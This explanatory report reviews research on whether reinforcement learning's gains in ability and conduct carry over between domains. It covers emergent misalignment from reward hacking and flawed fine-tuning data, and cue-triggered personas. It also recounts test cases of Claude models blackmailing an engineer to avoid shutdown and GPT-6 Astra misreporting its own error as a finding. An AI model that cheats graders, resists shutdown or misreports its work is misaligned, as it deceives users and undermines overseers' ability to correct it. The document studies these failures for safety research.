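Using a model as the judge is a more serious limitation. The reward model learned from human preferences, and the judge may favour similar qualities, such as confidence and neat organisation. Chat training could then raise the model's scores without making it more useful. When Yin and colleagues brought in a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the lead shrank from 31 points to 13. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model also kept its lead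 after an adjustment for length and formatting. No people judged the responses, so it is unclear how much better users would find them.

The difference between 79.8 and 79.2 on MATH500 is three problems, which is well within the noise, since repeating one of the runs with a different random seed changed its score by two points. Training on checked mathematics did give a small advantage on the hardest contest problems, with 14.3 per cent solved compared with 11.7 per cent after chat training.

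### From one domain to another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and subjects that need a lot of background knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had been trained on and lost 3.19 points in others.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. One coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points in its domain and about 24 outside it. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on. The models differed in their data, algorithms and starting points, so this comparison can't show what caused the losses.

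Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, training three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at code, but the copies trained on mathematics and on code both got worse at knowledge-based subjects. The third copy, trained on knowledge-based questions, improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-based questions. The researchers attribute these results to mathematics and code both following fixed logical steps, while legal and medical questions share little structure.

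The starting model also affected the outcome. Mathematics training raised the original model's scores by 3.1 points on mathematics but lowered them by 1.8 points elsewhere. It raised a Llama model's scores by 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between mathematics and other tasks is about five points for both models. For someone using the model for other work, though, it matters more that the original model got worse at that work while the Llama model improved. The original model had already learned to reason step by step from a larger model's solutions, which may have left it less to gain than Yin and colleagues' untrained model.

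Agents also have trouble adapting to new environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one of their five environments, its score rose by an average of 41 points there but only about 3 points in the other four. Training in one of them, BabyAI, cut its success rate at online shopping from 29 to 10 per cent. The researchers link the weak results to differences in the background knowledge each environment requires, the information it shows and the commands it accepts.

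Agents do better when the environment stays familiar. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), the agent worked entirely in a terminal, by typing text commands. Reinforcement learning on about 800 environments from two of eight domains (debugging and system tasks) also improved its performance in untrained domains such as data and numerical work. Its working habits changed there too.

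Puzzles about cause and effect allow a cleaner test because a program can generate thousands of new ones. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), each puzzle describes a network of ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities that connect them. An association question asks what observing one variable implies about another. An intervention question asks what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if someone had set a variable differently, given what was actually observed.

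Training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on association questions alone raised its accuracy on intervention questions from 84.3 to 94.3 per cent. Training on intervention questions raised its accuracy on association questions from 66.5 to 81.9 per cent, and that of a 7-billion-weight model from 23.9 to 60.1 per cent. These models had learned to add up probabilities a few variables at a time, a method that works for more than one kind of question. However, all the questions used the same layout and much of the same arithmetic, so the new questions were fairly similar to the ones used in training.

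How well ability carries over depends heavily on the training domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested twelve pairs of training and test domains and found an improvement over the untrained model in nine. Training on mathematics improved results in every other domain, by as much as 26 points, but training on SQL, a database query language, lowered the mathematics result by 4 points. The paper also calculates guarantees that, unlike the VC bound, are tight enough to be informative. Calculating them requires correct answers from the test domain, so a developer couldn't do it for restructuring plans.

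Training a model on one subject can make it worse at others. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a small set of coding tasks cut a model's mathematics score by 13.8 per cent, and that training on history questions cut its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by 8.5 per cent.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) concludes from such differences that a developer that chooses tasks by how fast the model is learning them may spend too much of its training on a domain that helps with little else. Zarov and colleagues' rule of favouring environments where scores were changing carries this risk. The paper proposes estimating a domain's wider benefit from the changes that training already makes to the model's weights.

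### Gains that only look like transfer

A model's score in an untrained domain can rise because the model has learned to format its answers so that the test can process them, even if no ability has carried over. Before mathematics training, Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model scored 9.8 per cent on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Many of its programs didn't run because the model had written line breaks as a backslash followed by the letter n. When the researchers replaced these with real line breaks, the score rose to 43.1 per cent. Mathematics training then raised it to 65.7 per cent, a gain of about 23 points, which would have appeared to be about 56 points without the correction.

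Yin and colleagues also checked whether answer format explained the improvement on MATH500. After mathematics training, the share of problems with a correct solution but a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent, and the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 per cent. Better answer formatting therefore accounts for little of the gain. But the researchers counted responses that repeated text endlessly or only restated the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement may be tidier output.

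A model can improve in an untrained domain while reasoning less. The smallest model in Lu and colleagues' experiment, with 3 billion weights, scored 22.9 per cent on intervention questions before training on association questions and 46.1 per cent after. Nearly all of the gain was on the easiest questions, while the score on medium-difficulty questions rose only from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent. In the samples the researchers examined, at least 80 per cent of the trained 3-billion-weight models' answers gave a result without working through the probabilities, compared with at most 40 per cent before training.

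Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. If a benchmark's solutions were in the pretraining data, almost any later training that gets the model to answer in an orderly way might lead it to reproduce them. An improvement in mathematics after training on science would then look like transfer. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their training problems and their tests, but this doesn't remove solutions from the pretraining data.

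Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on eight mathematics problems, and its MATH500 score rose by 32.1 points. Training it on eight science problems instead raised the score by 32.3 points. Eight science problems contain very little mathematics, so the training must mainly have brought out something the model already had from earlier stages. That could have been mathematical skill, a habit of writing answers in the expected form, remembered solutions, or a mixture of these.

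The Llama model in the same experiment gained 10.8 points from eight mathematics problems and 7.3 from eight science problems. Rahman and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' larger gains to pretraining. To test this, they trained a related Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on written-out solutions. It then learned from eight problems much as the Qwen models had. The Qwen gains are therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do for a model with less relevant pretraining, or in a subject that pretraining covered less. The researchers also cite earlier findings that random or wrong scores during training sometimes work as well as correct ones, and that understating a model's performance before training can exaggerate its gains.

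New tests reduce the risk of contamination. The 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, took place after the release of the Qwen3 models. When Yin and colleagues allowed only a few attempts at each problem, their trained models did better than the untrained one. With 32 attempts, the untrained model solved 36.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 30.0 per cent after mathematics training and 26.7 per cent after chat training. The contest has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two or three problems. Still, there is no evidence here that training allowed the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

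*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) controls for format more carefully. Researchers trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and the models improved on four general benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than the earlier imitation stage. The training included no problems from the benchmarks and no practice in their answer formats, which is good evidence that the models did not improve by learning the formats, although they may have seen the benchmarks in pretraining.

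### Two readings of the results

One interpretation is that practice on checkable tasks teaches general habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping track of intermediate results. This explains why mathematics training often helps with code, why Lu and colleagues' larger models improved on kinds of question they hadn't practised, and why the terminal agents got better at tasks they weren't trained on. It doesn't easily explain why an agent that had learned to shop improved so little in a simulated house, or why mathematics training made a model worse at law and medicine.

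The other reading is that gains stay close to the trained domain. This accounts for the results with new environments and for Kordi and colleagues' finding that benefits shrink as the difference in difficulty grows. It also fits the limited effect of checked answers on chat. But it can't explain why chat prompts did almost as much for mathematics as mathematics prompts, or why eight science problems did as much as eight mathematics problems.

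Both sets of results are easier to explain if reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly strengthened abilities the models already had from pretraining. Training on almost any prompts could then improve a model's mathematics if its pretraining data had included enough of it. An unfamiliar set of commands would remain difficult because neither pretraining nor post-training had covered it. Open-ended writing would improve only when a grader rewarded the qualities particular to such writing.

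This account may hold less well for the much longer training that leading developers do. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, a model trained only on hard problems became steadily better at solving problems it could not solve before training, even with 128 attempts at each. That looks more like learning something new, though the problems were still mathematical ones with checkable answers.

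Each reading implies a different result for the museum volunteer's catalogue. If checkable tasks teach general reasoning, more practice on code and mathematics should help with the whole job. If gains stay close to the trained domain, that practice should help little unless the training also includes similar records work. If training mainly draws on what the model learned in pretraining, the model should handle the parts that resemble ordinary database work but struggle with the abandoned program's file format, because it has probably read very little about it.

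## Experiments on whether conduct carries over

A model can learn bad conduct from the same tasks that improve its abilities. For example, if a grader rewards code that only appears to work, the model may get better at programming and also learn to cheat. Researchers have tested whether such habits spread beyond the training tasks, and whether safety training in one setting still works in another. In these experiments, both good and bad conduct sometimes carried over to very different tasks and sometimes disappeared after a small change of setting.

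### Cheating learned in coding environments

Most experiments on conduct use artificial training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead used environments from the company's own training runs. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in tests unrelated to those tasks.

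A model is misaligned if it acts in ways its developers wouldn't want, for instance by deceiving its users. When training on a narrow task causes such behaviour on unrelated tasks, researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) summarise how well several remedies tried by MacDiarmid and colleagues worked. RLHF on chat-style prompts removed the misaligned behaviour in tests that resembled chats, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem was solved. But in some tests where the model worked as an agent, up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained. For example, a model that misbehaved in 30 of 100 agent tasks before this training might still have misbehaved in 21 afterwards.

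Inoculation prompting worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and left this permission out of the tests. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. The researchers suggest that a model learns from its pretraining data to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. The timing of the permission seems to matter. When the researchers added it to finished attempts and fine-tuned the model on those, misalignment remained, especially in agent tests.

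The result is harder to interpret because the model had help discovering the cheats. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described them. In another, the model first trained on invented documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts. These documents might have changed the model's conduct before it had cheated. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can make a model cheat more or less often (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

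MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that their documents alone did not increase misalignment. Outsiders can't check this on the original model because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and training environments private. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026), and the documents alone increased misalignment in two of them.

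Priming may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. After training on the documents, the larger of two Olmo models learned to cheat and then behaved significantly worse than a copy that went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. The comparison was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because its copy also got slightly worse. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family never learned to cheat from the documents. Priming is also fairly realistic because, as Golechha and colleagues point out, writing about reward hacking could easily get into pretraining data and may already have.

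The effect was also uneven. In the runs where the Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents, they misbehaved in 6 to 13 per cent of cases on average across six tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 per cent in one run. Inoculation did not clearly help. A reader of the post by Golechha and colleagues noticed that inviting the models to cheat gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result, but the rates were low and the error bars wide.

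### Narrow training with wide effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) first observed emergent misalignment in a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws and no warning about them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. In the standard tests, models trained on the same flawed code also did not do this if users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code probably mattered more than the code itself.

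Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with risky financial advice, and even with odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. To compare such cases, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, they measured the change as

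$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100 per cent. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and was not clearly related to model size. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's average may be so low because the fine-tuning method changed only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

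The usual test, the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, can also miss the effect. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to those questions at an average rate of 0.00, but on the broader test they shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination.

The effect depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data in the model's internal representations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used each model's representations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and scored how harmful its answers to the test prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Li and colleagues averaged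 the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, the effect shrank by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also doubt the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil character, because when they instructed the original models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relation to distance.

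Good conduct might spread in the same way, but this is a guess, because Li and colleagues tested only harmful training data. If it does, safety training on ordinary chats would help the museum volunteer with an abandoned file format less than it would help someone asking about a holiday.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such results. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent repair came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

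### Conduct that depends on cues

A model that passes a general safety test may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, prompts that resembled a coding task raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can remove the general misbehaviour but leave the misbehaviour that such cues trigger.

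In one test, researchers fine-tuned models on recipes that were harmless except for the fish recipes, which contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the models pairs of questions that were identical except that one mentioned fish or the sea. In other tests, they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chats, or on the code first and the chats afterwards.

| Fine-tuning data | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
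|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A "fishing trip" instead of a "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | Answer to be formatted as a piece of Python code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer to be formatted as a piece of Python code | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of preparing materials for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

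The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect in the teaching case. The third row is the most encouraging because later training on ordinary chats removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue present.

Inoculation prompting can make a trained behaviour depend on unexpected cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31 per cent of replies when asked its name in a format from the training data. For inoculation, the researchers trained new copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these copies claimed to be Hitler nearly every time the instruction was present and hardly ever without it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt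 any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of cues triggered the persona.

MacDiarmid and colleagues may have had more success with inoculation because their model trained on its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors by training models on deliberately wrong trivia answers. GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to the inoculation prompt 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. But the rate also fell to 6.3 per cent when the researchers kept the format of the reasoning and deleted its text, so the reasoning itself accounts for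 only part of the drop.

These small experiments fine-tuned models on deliberately harmful data and did not use reinforcement learning. Their main warning is that testing could miss bad behavior when developers don't know what triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the harmful data. A developer who doesn't know that a few faulty environments taught a model to cheat would have little reason to test it with prompts that resemble those environments, but customers might send such prompts every day.

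### Training as selection among behaviours

Training might remove bad conduct in one setting and leave it in another because it mainly changes which of its existing behaviours a model uses. Barzdukas and colleagues express this idea by describing a model as a weighted mixture of patterns of behaviour:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Here π*ᵢ* is one pattern, which assigns a probability to each response *y* to a prompt *x*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Training changes them by adjusting a number η*ᵢ* for each pattern, which sets that pattern's share of the total:

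$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\eta_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\eta_k)}$$

If pattern *i* has an average score of *rᵢ* on the training tasks and the whole mixture averages *r̄*, then reinforcement learning changes η*ᵢ* at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A pattern gains weight if it scores above the average and loses weight if it scores below. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, unless all the patterns score the same, the weight of every pattern below the best score eventually shrinks to zero. If several patterns tie for the best score, those that started with more weight increase their lead over the rest.

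Suppose a model sometimes can't open a file it needs. It has three patterns of behavior: always admitting this, admitting it only when the grader can tell, and never admitting it. Their starting weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In training the grader can always tell, so the patterns score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, for a weighted average of 0.72. The weights then change at rates of 0.024, 0.040 and −0.064. Training removes the third pattern, but it also widens the second pattern's lead over the first. The training process is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the first two patterns get the same score.

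The proof treats the patterns as fixed, but training a real network can also change them. Barzdukas and colleagues' two-label experiment tested whether a language model would behave like the idealised mixture. In that experiment, training on A questions cut accuracy on identical B questions to zero. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and named the planted pattern that answered A "Alice" and the one that answered B "Bob". Before the reinforcement learning, the model used each name about half the time.

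Training on A rewarded correct answers, not the use of a particular name, yet the model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Training on B had the opposite effect, favouring Bob. The model's final accuracy on A was 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent Gemma had scored before the researchers altered it, so the reinforcement learning seems to have added no ability and only changed when the model used the ability it already had.

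A larger version had six labels, A to F, and 20 patterns, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. After training on A, D and F, the model got about 60 per cent of the questions with those labels right and refused every question labelled B, C or E.

In this design, training on more labels makes the model more likely to refuse questions with the other labels. If all 20 patterns start with equal weight and training covers only A, the ten patterns that answer A tie for the best score. Four of them also answer B, so the model would attempt 40 per cent of B questions. Adding D to the training leaves four patterns, one of which answers B, so the share falls to 25 per cent. Adding F leaves a single pattern, which doesn't answer B. This happens because the researchers gave each pattern exactly three labels. If one pattern had answered all six, the model might have learned to use it.

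Another version used the years 2024 to 2027 as labels. The model could follow one of three patterns, answering questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. At first it followed the 2024 pattern 78 per cent of the time. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 pattern dominant, at 81 per cent, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 pattern to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who regularly retrained such a model on recent use would fix each year's failures but meet new ones the next year.

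The researchers planted the patterns in these versions too, so the results don't show how common such failures are. The two-label result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of exam questions. It is unknown whether ordinary training leaves a model with patterns divided so neatly between training and use.

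### What earlier training leaves behind

Leading models go through several stages of training, and conduct from one stage can carry over to the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with small agents that search mazes for objects. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then learned to reach a second object. Finally, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes that contained two objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first.

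The agents' choices were consistent, although they had not been trained to choose between objects. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the agent's usual choice in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal, even when the second goal shared none of them.

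Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum makes the goal attractive enough. Suppose an agent learns about shape four times as fast as about colour, and training continues until the goal is worth 1. After training on red crosses, the cross shape is worth 0.8 and red is worth 0.2. The agent then trains on red rings. Because red is already worth 0.2, training adds only 0.8, of which 0.64 goes to the ring shape and 0.16 to red, raising red to 0.36. A red ring is now worth 1 and a red cross 1.16, so an agent that met both would tend to go to the red cross, its old goal.

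The full model allows for more complicated links between features. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, and one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. The agents were tiny networks in simple mazes, where Brown and Young could list every colour and shape in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of the features that influence a language model's conduct.

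### Getting good conduct to carry over

In tests built around invented ethical dilemmas, Claude 4 models that Anthropic had released sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that didn't cover such situations. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, but in the tests the model acted as an agent and could, for example, read and send a company's emails.

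Some researchers suspect that where safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced dilemmas like those in the tests and resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. So did a small set of chats in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

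| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats resembled the tests much less than the other data did, since the AI had no tools and nothing to gain. Yet it took about 28 times as much data closely resembling the tests to produce the same improvement. The quality of the chats was essential. A model had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

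Improvements from two other methods also carried over to the tests. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The second method was to add tool descriptions to the existing chat environments and make their system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) more varied. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but models trained with them improved faster on the agent tests. A developer may therefore not need to build a realistic environment for every setting in which it wants a model to behave well.

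Training on copies of a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after it was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas but received the newer kinds of safety training.

Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, and other developers' models may respond differently. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The methods seem best suited to settings that safety training has missed, whereas the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment had been rewarded for bad conduct during training.

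### Whether abilities outrun alignment

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in a 2022 essay that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Systems learn the same lessons about how to reason accurately and make plans that work from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all, so training on almost anything difficult pushes a system towards general competence. However, a competent system could pursue almost any aim, and Soares sees no comparable force pushing its aims towards those its developers want.

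Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection produced hunger and sexual desire because they led people to leave more descendants. When humans could reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares adds that clever people are eager to correct their false beliefs but have no wish to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Similarly, a model may correct a programming error after the program crashes, but it gets no such signal when its aim is slightly wrong, because it evaluates the results by that same aim.

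He predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend far beyond its training, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and that its good behaviour will not extend as far. For example, a developer might train a system to let people switch it off. If the system became good enough at planning, it would recognise that being switched off would stop it from achieving its aims, whatever they are, and might start to resist.

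Soares reports that some people object that natural selection was unintelligent, while developers can foresee the problem and change the training. He accepts that this gives developers a better chance, but thinks current proposals mostly avoid the central difficulty. Others, he reports, doubt that human abilities departed so sharply from earlier evolutionary trends, or credit human success to culture, which AI systems can already access through human writing. If they are right, AI may improve gradually enough for developers to notice and repair alignment failures. Soares responds that humans far surpass other animals, in flight for instance, but he leaves much of this debate unresolved.

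Another objection is that no evidence could count against his view. He sees a model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way, because he expects models to do well on such measures before the sharp turn. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AI systems reaching certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he admits he can't specify those levels in advance.

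Experiments on current models don't support a general rule that abilities carry over further than conduct. Xi and colleagues' agents improved very little outside the environment where they trained, so ability can fail to carry over too. Emergent misalignment shows that bad conduct can spread very widely. The clearest results on good conduct differ widely. Safety training on chats left up to 70 per cent of the misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' agent tests, while training on advice chats left about 5 per cent in Kutasov and colleagues' tests. The models and tests were different, and only MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had learned to cheat during training. Still, the results from advice chats show that safety training without any agent tasks can greatly improve how a model behaves as an agent.

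## Tests of AI on real work

Most of the experiments on whether abilities and conduct carry over used small models, but several organisations have tested the leading models on the kind of work people are paid to do. These models solve nearly every problem on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but most of their output in the tests of real work is not good enough to use without changes.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

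For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI models three tasks from his own job, and none of the results was good enough to use. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for a complex economic model, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from those of the original. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article about a survey but left out some of the survey's questions. Ho sent it about 40 comments in two rounds, but the article still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, got the main text onto Substack but made up the footnotes.

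In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger trial. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

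Epoch scored the work with rubrics, using the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could leave the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. According to Hong and colleagues, if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that it can do 65 per cent of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Astra could have found the mistake from its own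 results, but it would have had to investigate why so many answers were missing.

Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple chart. The leading models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

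Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that those two models and four others all fell short of the standard for an Epoch employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The way Epoch chooses tasks makes its test harder for any model to pass. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the 65 per cent is an average over the 11 remaining tasks, adding back one task with a perfect score would raise it to about 68. The difference is small, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always be tasks that they fail, and progress will show up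 partly in the list of removed tasks.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 98 per cent of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Its 65 per cent on Epoch's 11 tasks is the share of criteria it met, and Epoch would not have accepted its work on any of them unchanged, so the gap is larger than the two percentages suggest. Epoch's staff do these kinds of task regularly, whereas very few people could solve the mathematics problems.

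Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that on checkable tasks Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The two leaders still tied on the 11 tasks from Epoch's work, though that is too few to reveal a small difference.

### Freelance projects

Epoch's trials cover one organisation, whose staff chose both the tasks and the standard. The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet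 新智元.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

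Some reports give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1 per cent, which corresponds to 35 successes among 218 projects. The evaluators had results for only those projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The newer figure of 15.8 per cent corresponds to 38 successes among all 240 projects, so it probably includes the missing results.

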